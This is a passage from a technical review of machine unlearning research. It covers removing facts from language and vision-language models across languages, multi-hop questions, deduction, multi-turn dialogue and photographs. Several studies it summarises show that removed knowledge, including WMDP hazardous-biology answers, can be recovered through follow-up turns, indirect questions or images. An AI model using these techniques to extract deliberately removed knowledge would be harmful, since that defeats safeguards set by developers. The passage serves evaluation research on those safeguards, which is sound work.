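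The lower numbers for Spanish and Afrikaans don't mean that removal worked better there, because the model had learned those facts only indirectly and could presumably answer fewer of them from the start. The score doesn't correct for this. A second measure from Hwang and colleagues suggests that removal worked less well in these two languages. It shows how well the answers' probabilities separate removed facts from retained ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 1% removed, it was 0.99 in the trained languages but only 0.70 in the two held-out ones.

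### Choosing source languages on a budget

Running the removal in every language would require translating every deletion request, so Skow and colleagues ask which few source languages would best cover the rest. Their method, COVER, chooses these languages before the removal and needs only harmless facts from the retain set, translated into each candidate language.

COVER first measures how well the model lines up two languages. It feeds the model the same facts in both and compares the activations at the end of each prompt. Let $a(i, j)$ be the similarity between fact $i$ in the source language $s$ and fact $j$ in the target language $t$. The alignment of the pair is

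$$M_{s \to t} = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \left[a(i,i) - \max_{j \neq i} a(i,j)\right].$$

The score is high if a fact's activations resemble those of its own translation much more than those of any other fact. Subtracting the similarity to the closest wrong match matters because all activations in a language model tend to be fairly similar.

In the simple version, COVER assumes that each remaining language benefits from whichever source aligns with it best. For a set of sources $S$ and the remaining languages $T$, it calculates

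$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

and picks the set with the highest value. The full version scores each set on six summaries of these alignments, with weights fitted to 180 results from earlier removals. On new requests to remove TOFU authors, both versions chose the same languages for Aya and Qwen. On a request to remove documents from another dataset, they chose differently for Qwen, and the full version's choice left 32% of the access in the remaining languages, compared with 39% for the simple version's.

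The tests used models taught in six languages, with three of the six as sources, which allows 20 possible sets. On new deletion requests with a group that included Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, COVER left 7.8% to 27.3% less residual access in the other three languages than the average set did. Access was 29% instead of 39% at the top of this range, and 45% instead of 49% at the bottom. Choosing languages well helps, but much of the access remains. The smallest gain was smaller than the variation between Llama's training runs, and reusing the best set from an earlier request worked about three times as well for that model. On news articles with human translations, the gains were at most 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen.

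The languages that work best individually may not make the best set. English was the best single source in eight of nine tests, but the best set of three excluded it in three of the nine. For Llama, the three strongest individual sources were English, Spanish and Chinese. After facts were removed in those languages, the model still gave complete answers to 32% of questions about them, compared with 26% for COVER's choice of English, Arabic and Japanese. Strong sources may cover the same neighbors and leave the same gaps.

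Skow and colleagues also ran the removal in all six languages. The table gives averages over nine models. They identified the best set of three after seeing the results. The last column shows the drop in probability for facts the model should have kept.

| Removal in | Complete answers still given | Gibberish replies | Loss on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
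| Best three languages | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six languages | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Removal in all six languages produced more than five times as much gibberish as removal in English alone, but the best set of three languages produced four times as much. The loss on the retain set was about the same for six languages as for English alone, so the harm to other facts was modest in this test. The stronger reason to limit the number of languages is the work of translating each request into every language a user might type. Even after removal in all six languages, the model still gave complete answers to about one in seven questions.

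### When a request covers one language only

All these studies treat wider forgetting as better. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, add requests to remove a fact in one language but keep it in the others. They taught Llama 3.1 facts in ten languages about events after its release, and paired each fact to be forgotten with a similar one to keep. For instance, a model that must forget the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics should still know about the closing ceremony.

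Such a request falls outside the usual definition of unlearning because it has no natural reference model. A model trained on the fact in the nine other languages might well carry it over to the tenth. Shao and colleagues therefore describe this part as a stress test of how well the spread of forgetting can be controlled.

The six methods tested failed in opposite ways. When the request covered all languages, the fact survived in some of them, and when it covered one, the forgetting spread to others. Both failures occur because the methods train on questions in a single language, and nothing in that training indicates how far the removal should reach, so the forgetting spreads to some languages but not all under either request. Some models also kept nearly all their general ability in the ten languages while losing many of the paired facts, so a general test of multilingual ability would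 have missed the damage.

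## Questions that reach a removed fact through other facts

A user can ask about a person without naming them, for example by asking who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. To answer this multi-hop question, a model needs to know that Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining* and that Stephen King wrote it. If only facts about King were removed, the model should still know the first fact but not the second, so it should be unable to answer.

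Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) gave an early description of this problem in *Breaking Chains*. Suppose Elon Musk asks a developer to remove his personal data. The model should then fail to name the CEO of Tesla or to give the birthplace of Tesla's CEO. They tested this with MQuAKE, a set of questions built from chains of two to four linked Wikidata facts. They removed 523 single facts, usually no more than one per chain, and checked whether the correct answer was still the model's top prediction.

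The table shows the percentage correct before and after negative preference optimization (NPO) with a retain term.

| Model | Removed facts, asked directly | Chains with a removed fact | Chains of retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 99.2 → 66.8 | 98.1 → 90.0 | 98.3 → 95.4 |
| Phi-3.5 | 89.1 → 36.6 | 81.4 → 88.5 | 81.5 → 90.2 |

Phi lost more than half its score on the direct questions but got better at the chains that depend on the same facts. It also got better at chains of retained facts, so the extra training on the retain set probably improved its answers in general. Compared with its score on chains of retained facts, the removal lowered its score on chains that depend on removed facts by less than two points.

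A model can give the correct final answer even when it gets an intermediate fact wrong. When asked which continent the home country of the team Castres Olympique is in, the original Llama answered "Europe", even though it placed the team in the United Kingdom instead of France.

Choi and colleagues also propose a remedy that splits a question into steps, has the original model answer each one, and refuses to reply if the unlearned model assigns a low probability to any of these answers. This lowered Llama's score on chains with a removed fact from 90.0 to 7.4, and its score on retained chains from 95.4 to 86.2. But the developer has to keep running the original model, which still contains everything the user asked to remove.

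### A graph of what the model knew

MQuAKE's questions come from Wikidata, so they may miss much of what a particular model knows about a person. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead build the test from answers the model gave before the fact was removed.

The graph is built by asking the original model about Stephen King and converting its replies into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). The model is then asked about each new item, so *The Shining* leads to Jack Torrance. Each round adds fewer items, which keeps the graph small. For the famous people in RWKU, the graph had on average 58 items at a depth of one step, 104 at two and 141 at three. The model also rates how relevant each triple is to King, so that generic items such as "books" are removed. It also decides whether two names, such as "Stephen King"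 and "Stephen Edwin King", refer to the same person.

Each question follows a path through this graph. A one-hop question asks who wrote *The Shining*, and a two-hop question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. A three-hop question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel, or who married the author of the book about Torrance. Alias questions replace a name in the path with another name for the same thing. Shah and colleagues sample 100 questions of each kind. They intend to use only questions that the original model answered correctly, but it scores 84.1% on three-hop questions, so some that it failed evidently remained.

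They removed facts about two people at a time from Llama 3.1. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 12 methods and the average for all 12. ULD trains a second model on the forget set and subtracts that model's output scores from the main model's. The last column covers facts that the model should have kept, such as who the protagonist of *The Shining* is.

| Method | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Neighboring facts |
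|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 | 98.9 |
| Instruction only | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| GA | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| DPO | 22.1 | 30.9 | 34.6 | 49.7 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 | 47.1 |
| NPO with retain term | 16.3 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 65.3 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 | 74.2 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 | 77.2 |
| Average of 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 61.7 |

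With every unlearning method, the unlearned model gave more correct answers as the number of hops increased. The original model did worse on three-hop questions, so the increase is larger relative to its scores. On average, the unlearned models kept 20% of the original score on one-hop questions, 28% on two-hop questions and 40% on three-hop questions. Two other models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2, showed the same pattern.

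This is all the more surprising because a two-hop question requires a neighboring fact as well as the removed one. If the model answered it as two separate direct questions, it could be right at most 20% of the time, and only about 12% if the two kinds of failure were independent ($0.201 \times 0.617$). It was right 27% of the time. Either the model reaches the removed fact in some other way when it is part of a chain, or the sampled chains happen to involve better-known facts. The second explanation remains possible because the samples for each number of hops were separate. Asking for the same fact both directly and through a chain would distinguish between these explanations.

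Guessing is another possible explanation, since "Stephen King" is a good guess for the author of any horror novel. TOFU's invented authors are harder to guess, but the results were almost the same, with averages of 20.6%, 26.8% and 33.7%. ULD had a forget quality of 0.96, which made it statistically indistinguishable from the reference model on TOFU's own test, yet it answered 30.2% of the three-hop questions correctly. However, the results don't include the reference model's accuracy on these questions, so it is unknown how much of the removed information the models could still access.

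Using aliases for the items in the middle of two-hop questions raised the average only from 27.0% to 29.4%, with the largest increase, about five points, for task vectors. The 2024 test by Liu and colleagues renamed the target instead. Prompting the model to solve two-hop questions step by step left the average almost unchanged, at 26.9%. This is a little odd, because the second step is effectively the direct question, which the models usually failed. A removal that blocks the answer to a question may have less effect when the model states the same fact during its own reasoning.

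The new questions ranked the methods in nearly the same order as RWKU's own questions, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The extra hops would therefore add little for a developer choosing between methods, but they would help a good deal in checking whether a fact is gone.

### Direct and indirect questions inside the model

Shah and colleagues suggest that direct and multi-hop questions use different pathways through the model. On this account, the model retrieves the answer to a direct question in its middle layers, the main pathway that removal training disrupts, but retrieves the answer to a multi-hop question in later layers that the training leaves largely intact.

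The evidence comes from PatchScopes, a technique that turns activations into words. It records the activations at each layer as the model processes a question, then inserts them into a second prompt of simple repetitions, such as "cat is cat". If the model completes this prompt with "Stephen King", the inserted activations presumably represent King.

In the original model, King's name appeared in the middle layers for the direct question about *The Shining*. For the indirect question, about Jack Torrance, the book's title appeared in layers 1 to 11 and King's name somewhere in layers 12 to 32. After removal, King's name almost never appeared for the direct question, but the title and then the name still appeared for the indirect one.

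Shah and colleagues examined a single example, which they chose because the direct question failed and the indirect one succeeded. They describe the result as qualitative. Since the model answered the indirect question correctly, its late layers had to represent King in some form, so finding him there is unsurprising. The timing is more informative, but layers 12 to 32 include the middle of this 32-layer model, so the two pathways may overlap.

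PatchScopes also shows only where a name is readable, which need not be where the model uses it. A stronger test would copy the original model's middle-layer activations into the unlearned model during a direct question. If that restored the answer for many facts, and copying other layers did not, the explanation would have good support. The explanation also seems to conflict with the results of Xiang and colleagues, who found that removal mostly changed the late layers, which this explanation requires to stay intact. Their models and questions were different, so the two findings may both be right, but then removal disrupts different pathways in different cases.

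### Six kinds of reasoning

A chain of facts is one of several indirect routes to an answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares six kinds of indirect question, with 500 of each kind from MQuAKE and a smaller set about Harry Potter. One kind asks about a shared property, such as what the owls Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common.

The table shows the relative reduction in Llama 3.1's accuracy, in percent. The paper calls this forget quality, but it is a different measure from TOFU's forget quality. Attention shifting (AS) trains the model to attend less to the important words in the forget set.

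| How the question reaches the answer | GA | NPO | RMU | AS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 72.0 | 71.9 | 22.0 | 5.8 |
| Through a chain of facts | 82.8 | 60.6 | 33.0 | −16.3 |
| Through another name for the subject | 69.1 | 59.9 | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Through a property that two subjects share | 74.7 | 44.3 | 87.9 | 72.5 |
| By ruling out the alternatives | 33.3 | 31.4 | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| By applying a general rule to a case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 6.8 | −54.8 |
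| By reasoning back from a negation | 88.6 | 26.8 | 10.6 | −43.9 |

GA did worst on questions that rule out alternatives. RMU did well on those but barely affected answers to questions that apply a general rule, where GA did well. A test with only one of these kinds of question would therefore unfairly favor one method.

The results on chains were less consistent than in the study by Shah and colleagues. Across six methods and three models, removal was weaker on chains than on direct questions in 10 of 18 cases and stronger in the other eight. So extra hops often help bring out a removed fact, but not with every method and set of questions.

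The negative values mean accuracy rose after the removal. A value of −54.8 means the model answered 1.548 times as many questions correctly as before. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the original model scored at most 65% on these questions, so it had plenty of room to improve. The training may have taught it to answer this type of question, much as Phi improved on its chains in the earlier study. In that case, the rise is weak evidence of whether the target facts survived.

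Some questions don't require the removed facts. One of the Harry Potter samples states that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person won't learn it, then asks what follows. Someone who hasn't read the books can still conclude that this person is not Dumbledore's student. Removing the facts perfectly would therefore leave the score on such a question unchanged.

### Recall, deduction and information in the prompt

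A model can reach the right answer by recalling the removed fact as part of a chain, by deducing it from facts that nobody asked to remove, or by reading it in the prompt. Studies often count all three as leaks. Comparing the model with the reference model distinguishes them.

If a model still uses a removed fact as a step in answering a longer question, the removal has failed. For example, if the forget set contains everything that links Stephen King to his books, a reference model trained without that set can work out that Jack Torrance is a character in *The Shining*, but not who wrote it. An unlearned model that names King more often than the reference model does must have kept the link, however many steps the question requires.

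By contrast, the reference model can also use information in the prompt. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI coach reteaches a model removed material over several rounds of dialogue, and the model's accuracy rises steadily. The paper treats such recovery as a sign that the knowledge was suppressed rather than erased. But a model that had never known the material might also learn it from a good coach, so recovery is evidence of a failed removal only if the model learns faster or more fully than the reference model.

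Cases where a model could deduce a removed fact from others it still knows are harder to classify. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a removal "superficial" if the fact can still be deduced in this way, and "deep" only if a given set of deduction rules cannot derive it from the facts the model still knows.

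To measure this for real facts, Wei and colleagues removed 200 facts from each of two models, then searched for paths of up to three facts that still connected the subject to the answer. They asked the unlearned model whether each candidate fact was true, and it could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". They counted a fact as surviving if "Yes" was the most likely answer and the uncertainty was at most one bit, so the probability of "Yes" could be as low as 50%. A separate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how well the surviving facts supported the removed one.

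Including the supporting facts made the removals look less effective in nearly every setting, usually by at least a fifth. For example, when NPO trained a small set of added weights in Llama 3 on question-answer pairs, the removal score fell from 0.69 to 0.59, where 1 would mean nothing remained to infer the fact from. Methods that broke up more of the supporting facts usually did more harm. GA on all the weights scored 0.62, but only 26% of the model's answers about neighboring facts stayed the same.

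The examples show that this score mixes different things. In one, the model no longer confirms that Alexander Morten plays for the football club Wanderers F.C., but still confirms that he works there. The instructions to o4-mini define such near-synonyms as direct evidence. This is recall in another wording, so it should be counted as a failed removal.

In another example, the removed fact is that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still connects the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and identifies that company as the building's owner. These connections make the removed fact plausible but do not imply it.

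Some of the supporting facts are also false. One human rater, checking the same kind of evidence, inferred that Mooresville is in Iredell County from a chain of facts that placed Mecklenburg County inside the town of Pineville, when Pineville is actually in Mecklenburg County. A rater who can already see the answer can easily find a chain of facts that leads to it. Running the same procedure on false targets would show how often it finds support for them.

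Because o4-mini does the reasoning, the score estimates what a capable attacker could work out from the unlearned model's answers, including conclusions the model might never produce itself.

By the usual definition of unlearning, a method has not failed if the model correctly deduces a removed fact from retained ones, because the reference model has the same retained facts and could draw the same conclusion. If the model must not be able to deduce the answer, the forget set was too small. Suppose a developer wants to remove the fact that the novelist Joe Hill is Stephen King's son. A model that retains the facts that Owen King is Stephen King's son and that Joe Hill is Owen's brother can still deduce it, so the developer has to remove one of those facts as well. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this as a search backward from the target fact to the supporting facts that the developer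 has to remove.

Each additional supporting fact removed is one that was not part of the original request, and Choi and colleagues leave open how many hops a removal should cover. The right number depends on the purpose of the removal. Losing a few facts about a street may be worth it to remove a private address, but the facts that support King's authorship of *The Shining* include much of what the model knows about the novel.

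### Answers that return in conversation

Users also follow up on an answer they doubt. Pan and Wang (2026) tested such follow-ups in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, using WMDP's four-option questions on hazardous biology. After the model's first answer, they either asked it to reconsider or told it the answer was wrong. In one version of the second test, they also barred the model from choosing the same option again.

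Being told that an answer is wrong gives the model some information, so the level of chance rises. A model that guesses gets 25% right at first and a third of the rest on its second attempt, which makes

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 50\%$$

overall. The fairest figure is therefore the accuracy of the second guess on questions that the model first got wrong, where chance is 33%. The table shows the results for Llama 3, along with the score on MMLU, the broad academic exam, before any dialogue.

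| Model | First answer | After "reconsider" | Second guess after an error | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25 | 25 | 33 | 25 |
| Original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 | 57.4 |
| GA | 25.0 | 41.5 | 67.5 | 24.8 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 60.3 | 27.7 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 | 55.2 |

After unlearning with gradient ascent (GA) or negative preference optimization (NPO), the model's first answers were no more accurate than chance, but its second answers were far more accurate. The original model's second answers were less accurate than these only because the questions it had first answered wrong were mainly hard ones.

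The request to reconsider is even stronger evidence, because it contains no information about the answer. The NPO model changed 26% of its answers, and its accuracy rose by 22.9 points. At least 88% of the changes were therefore from a wrong option to the right one, compared with about a third if it had switched at random. On Zephyr, a second model, the same request had almost no effect after NPO, but second guesses were still right 59% of the time.

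GA and NPO seem to have hidden the biology by damaging the models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. Both models also dropped to about chance on general academic questions (the MMLU column). Three of the unlearned models in the study, built from two different originals, had the same first score, 24.90%, which would happen if each chose the same letter almost every time. Barring that letter forces the model to pick another, and its answers then reflect what it knows. The facts clearly remained, but a removal method that does this much damage to other subjects would have been unusable even if they hadn't.

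RMU kept most of the model's general ability, so its result is more informative. Pan and Wang attribute RMU's stability to rigidity, since the model changed only 18% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong. But rigidity can't explain the second guesses, because the model could not repeat its first answer and still did little better than chance. In this format, at least, the model could retrieve little of the biology after RMU.

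Earlier turns of a conversation had a smaller effect. Pan and Wang asked the model five other questions, corrected its mistakes, and then asked the test question. After NPO, Llama's accuracy rose from 25.3% to 31.3% when the five were multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and to 31.8% when they were about sociology. Sociology questions can't supply the missing biology, so the model was probably just regaining some of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

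The biology questions had the opposite effect on the RMU model. Its score on the removed material fell to 24.7%, and its MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 23.0%. Once the removed topic had come up, the model could no longer answer questions on other topics, so a user who mentions a virus early in a conversation may get useless answers for the rest of it.

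## Asking with a photograph instead of a name

A photograph, like a chain of facts, can identify Stephen King without naming him. The question "Where was this man born?", asked with a picture of him, contains no name, book title or other words specific to King, so a removal method that relies on such words may not stop the model from answering.

A vision-language model usually has three parts, which *CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) lists as an encoder, a projection layer and a language model. The encoder typically cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The projection layer converts these lists into the format of the language model's input tokens. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the question. If the model has seen enough captioned pictures of King, a new photograph of him can trigger much the same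 activations as his name, and the model can retrieve his birthplace from them.

Asking with a picture can work even for facts the model has never seen next to one. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught Google's Gemma 3 to name 100 invented people from computer-generated portraits. In separate text questions, they taught it each named person's favorite three-digit number. When they showed the model a new portrait of one of these people and asked for the number, it was right 65% of the time. A model that had learned the names from written descriptions of people's appearance, rather than portraits, gave the right number for a new description only 11% of the time.

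### Removing real facts through text or through pictures

In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the modality of the removal and of the test separately. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, has 250 targets, including people, landmarks, films and countries. The models they tested could recognize every target both by name and from a picture.

The facts come from Wikidata, and each question has two versions. One asks "What is Taylor Swift's place of birth?" The other shows a photograph of her and asks for the place of birth of the person in the image. The correct answer to both is West Reading, Pennsylvania. The texts used to remove the facts also come in two versions, one that names Swift and one that includes a photograph and refers to "the person in the picture." Liu and colleagues used one picture of each target for the removal and a different one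 for the test, so a method can't succeed just by making the model fail on one particular image.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-VL, a model with 8 billion parameters, before and after negative preference optimization (NPO) on all its weights. The relative change is in brackets.

| Question | Before | After removal with text | After removal with images |
|---|---|---|---|
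| Target named, direct | 85.1 | 49.8 (−41%) | 62.9 (−26%) |
| Target named, reworded | 82.0 | 55.6 (−32%) | 66.3 (−19%) |
| Target named, two hops | 69.7 | 53.1 (−24%) | 57.8 (−17%) |
| Target pictured, direct | 82.6 | 71.0 (−14%) | 45.2 (−45%) |
| Target pictured, reworded | 79.4 | 69.4 (−13%) | 53.8 (−32%) |
| Target pictured, two hops | 66.9 | 61.8 (−8%) | 50.7 (−24%) |
| Retained facts, subject named | 82.3 | 67.4 (−18%) | 69.8 (−15%) |
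| Retained facts, subject pictured | 80.8 | 68.9 (−15%) | 66.1 (−18%) |

Removing facts with text lowered accuracy by 41% on direct questions that named the target, but by only 14% on questions that used a picture instead. After this removal, the model replied that it didn't know exactly where Taylor Swift was born, but it answered "West Reading" when shown her photograph. Removing facts with images carried over better, lowering accuracy by 45% on picture questions and 26% on named ones. The two methods were about equally strong on their own type of question, so a difference in strength can't explain why removal with images carried over better.

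The same asymmetry appeared with gradient ascent (GA), direct preference optimization (DPO) and refusal tuning. It also appeared when the methods trained only a small set of added weights, and in a version of the model with 32 billion parameters. For the smaller model, the relative reduction was on average 21 percentage points smaller when facts removed with text were tested with images, and 12 points smaller when facts removed with images were tested with text.

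On picture questions, removal with text lowered accuracy by 14.0% for the targets and by 14.7% for facts the model should have kept (last two rows of the table). The small drop on the targets therefore looks like general damage rather than forgetting. The other three methods did no better when they trained all the weights. Refusal tuning lowered accuracy by 12% for the targets and 11% for the retained facts, and GA harmed the retained facts about twice as much as the targets.

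Removal with images lowered accuracy on named questions more for the targets than for the retained facts when the method was NPO, DPO or refusal tuning. With NPO, accuracy fell by 26% for the targets and 15% for the retained facts. But GA lowered accuracy by about 21% for both.

None of these removals was close to complete. Even when tested in the modality used for the removal, the model kept more than half of its accuracy on the targets, although some of the correct answers may be guesses.

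The asymmetry may arise because text training can make an answer less likely by changing how the model processes the target's name, and a question with a photograph bypasses that change. Training with a photograph involves no name, so it must interfere with either recognizing the face or retrieving the fact. If it interferes with retrieval, the model should also do worse on questions that use the name. A low score on "Where was this person born?" can mean that the model has lost the birthplace or that it no longer recognizes the person. Asking the model who is in each picture after the removal would help separate these two effects.

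### How the model first learned the fact

Removing facts with images doesn't always carry over to text questions. *CAUSE* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested such removals in LLaVA-1.5 using UMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented people. NPO lowered accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions with a picture from 88% to 44%, but on the text versions only from 74% to 68%. Much of the drop on picture questions was again general damage, since accuracy on picture questions about retained facts also fell, from 90% to 54%.

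The two benchmarks differ in how the models learned the facts. The people in UMU-Bench are fictional, so the model learned about them in fine-tuning, presumably from both text and pictures. It may have stored each fact separately for the two kinds of question, just as a model taught a fact in several languages may store it separately for each language. Qwen3-VL learned the UNLINK-VL facts in pretraining. It probably learned few birthplaces from photographs, so it must answer a picture question about Swift using what it learned from text.

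Wen and colleagues directly tested the effect of how a model learns names. They taught one copy of Gemma 3 the names of their invented people from portraits and another copy from written descriptions. They then tried to remove the names from each copy, using either portraits or descriptions. Gradient ascent did too much damage, so they trained the model to give wrong names instead. They measured how much less often it gave the original names for new portraits and new descriptions.

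| Names learned from | Removal with | Effect on portraits | Effect on descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Descriptions | Similar to descriptions | Similar to portraits |
| Portraits | Portraits | Similar to descriptions | Similar to portraits |
| Portraits | Descriptions | Small | Much larger |
| Descriptions | Portraits | Larger | Clearly smaller |

Removal worked about equally well for portraits and descriptions when it used the modality in which the model had learned the names, but otherwise it mainly affected the modality it used. As with languages, a model taught from portraits probably has to draw on what it learned from them when it names a person from a description, and overwriting its response to descriptions leaves that knowledge in place.

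If this pattern held in UNLINK-VL, removal with text would carry over to pictures, because the models presumably learned most of those facts from text. But the opposite happened. One explanation is that Wen and colleagues removed a different kind of fact. Their portraits and descriptions both show what a person looks like, and the name is the answer. In UNLINK-VL, only the text question includes the name. The removal methods may also matter, since training a model to give wrong names differs from lowering the probability of true statements. How a model learned a fact clearly matters, but developers can't yet use these results to choose between text and pictures for a particular deletion request.

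An earlier experiment by Dontsov and colleagues had a true reference model. They gave faces to the fictitious authors in TOFU, trained LLaVA on the texts and 3,770 captioned images, and then used text, images or both to remove 20 of those authors. On tasks with images, a score combining overlap, answer probability and the truth ratio was 0.35 before removal and 0.19 for the reference model.

After DPO with text, the score was 0.42, higher than before the removal. After DPO with images, it was 0.23, which corresponds to a residual access of 0.25. The gap was smaller for NPO, which scored 0.29 with text and 0.24 with images, and the image version also removed more of the knowledge that was meant to be kept. Dontsov and colleagues report both 0.22 and 0.28 for DPO with text and images together, so small differences mean little here. The difference between 0.42 and 0.23 is much larger, and it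 is consistent with UNLINK-VL's finding that text is a poor way to remove facts the model can still recall from a picture.

### Naming a face and confirming a name

Sometimes the fact to be removed is the name that belongs to a face. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, compared 13 methods for removing it. They tried to make the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL forget the faces of three celebrities while still recognizing seven others. They asked for the name in the original wording and in a new wording, and also asked, as a yes-or-no question, whether the picture showed a particular person.

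The table gives the percentage of target photographs that the model still recognized after some of these methods were applied. The last column shows how often it correctly named the other seven people when asked in the original wording. RAZOR and HFRU change only the image encoder, and MMUnlearner changes selected weights.

| Method | Name, original wording | Name, new wording | Yes or no | Other people named |
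|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 83.0 | 98.0 | 81.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| RMU | 46.0 | 2.0 | 76.7 | 40.6 |
| RAZOR | 6.0 | 7.0 | 93.0 | 40.3 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 86.9 |
| HFRU | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 99.1 |

With most methods, the new wording recovered very little, but the yes-or-no question often recovered the celebrity's identity. After MMUnlearner, the model never named any of the three celebrities, yet it confirmed their identity in 41% of the photographs. After RAZOR, it named them in 6% and confirmed their identity in 93%. Like a multiple-choice question, a yes-or-no question supplies the answer, so the model only has to match the name to the face.

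These figures probably overstate recognition somewhat. The correct answer for a target photograph is always "yes", so a model that tends to answer "yes" would appear to recognize the person. Asking the same question with wrong names would reveal that tendency. With only three celebrities, one unusually recognizable face could also shift the results.

HFRU trains the image encoder with reinforcement learning, penalizing replies that contain words associated with the target. Of the 13 methods, only HFRU made the model fail all three kinds of question about the target but still name nearly everyone else. But HFRU leaves the language model unchanged, and a question typed without a picture doesn't pass through the image encoder. If someone used HFRU to remove Stephen King's face, the model would still answer "Where was Stephen King born?" as before.

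Copyright holders may also want a model to stop recognizing an image. In *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026) built a benchmark around 20 invented characters and logos. A question about a character's primary ability, for example, might identify the character by name or by a picture. The pictures show characters in different settings and media, such as an action figure or a T-shirt print. The training data contain both kinds of question, and 5% of these questions form the forget set.

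GA removed much more on text questions than on questions with pictures, as did a variant that also keeps the model's predictions on retained data close to the original ones. Kwon and colleagues suggest that such methods mainly break associations in text and leave the link between the picture and the facts intact. DPO and gradient difference removed so little that they showed almost no gap between text and picture questions. On LLaVA-1.5, the answers after DPO still contained 89% of the key words they should have lost, compared with 18% after GA. However, GA also made answers about the other characters and logos far less fluent.

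### Why text works better for unsafe requests

A study of unsafe content seems to support the opposite choice of modality. In *Words Before Pixels* (2026), Yao, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop LLaVA-1.5 from complying with harmful requests about images. They prepared the training examples in three forms: the image with its question, the question with a one-sentence caption in place of the image, and the image with a generic prompt. They used NPO with a retain term for all the removals.

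The main score is the share of unsafe test requests that the model refused or answered with something irrelevant. It was 0.287 before training. The first three rows of the table use the same number of examples.

| Training examples | Unsafe requests refused or missed | Safe requests refused or missed |
|---|---|---|
| 341 with image and question | 0.326 | 0.190 |
| 341 with image only | 0.355 | 0.215 |
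| 341 with text only | 0.476 | 0.235 |
| 1,000 with text only | 0.588 | 0.260 |
| 1,000 with text only, 500 with image and question | 0.975 | 0.351 |

Text was the most effective single form when sets were the same size, but the strongest result came from adding examples with images to the text. That mixture had 50% more examples than the largest text-only set, so the extra data may explain part of its advantage. Yao and colleagues also compared three mixtures of 441 examples each. The one that was mostly text scored 0.572, and the other two scored below 0.4.

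The model refused or missed about 11% of safe requests before training and 35% after training on the strongest mixture. Since irrelevant replies to unsafe requests count as successes, some of the gain could come from the model getting worse at answering questions about images.

The result differs mainly because this task removes a behavior rather than a fact. A caption can state everything that makes a request harmful, so a model that learns from captions to refuse such requests can also refuse when an image shows similar content. The caption of a photograph of Stephen King, however, might describe an older man with glasses, and training on that description would not affect the link between King's face and his birthplace. If the caption named him instead, this would be the same text-based removal that carried over poorly in UNLINK-VL.

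Yao and colleagues expect their findings to apply mostly to targets that language can express, and they suggest that identities and other visual targets may need more training with images. Dontsov and colleagues had raised a related objection to an earlier safety study, which found that training on text was enough. They argued that its data were made for suppressing harmful output rather than removing particular knowledge, and so might make removal look more effective than it is.

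### Editing the answer and scoring each fact twice

One remedy is to train on both forms of every question, with a picture and without one. On UMU-Bench, this made NPO's forgetting much more even across the two forms. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about the facts to be forgotten fell to 40% with a picture and 32% without one. But the model also lost much of what it should have kept, with accuracy on the retained facts falling to 45% and 40%.

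Li and colleagues therefore looked for a place in the model where both kinds of question meet. A picture question and a text question about the same fact produce different activations while the model reads them, but in both cases the model must then write the answer one token at a time. Their method, CAUSE, leaves all the original weights alone and adds a small correction to the activations from the end of the question onward:

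$$\bar h = h + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,(hA)B$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one position in one layer, $A$ and $B$ are small trainable matrices, $k$ is the number of directions the correction can use, and $\alpha$ sets the correction's size. Both modalities share the same matrices. During training, CAUSE gives more weight to whichever modality still has the larger loss on a fact.

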